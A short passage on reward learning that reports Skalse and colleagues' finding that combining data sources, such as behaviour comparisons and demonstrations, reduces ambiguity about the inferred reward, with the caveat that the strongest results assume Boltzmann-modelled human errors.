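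Collecting a different kind of data may be more useful. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out rewards that the other allows. For example, comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, which demonstrations in a single environment cannot. But the strongest results for comparisons also assume that people's errors follow the Boltzmann model.
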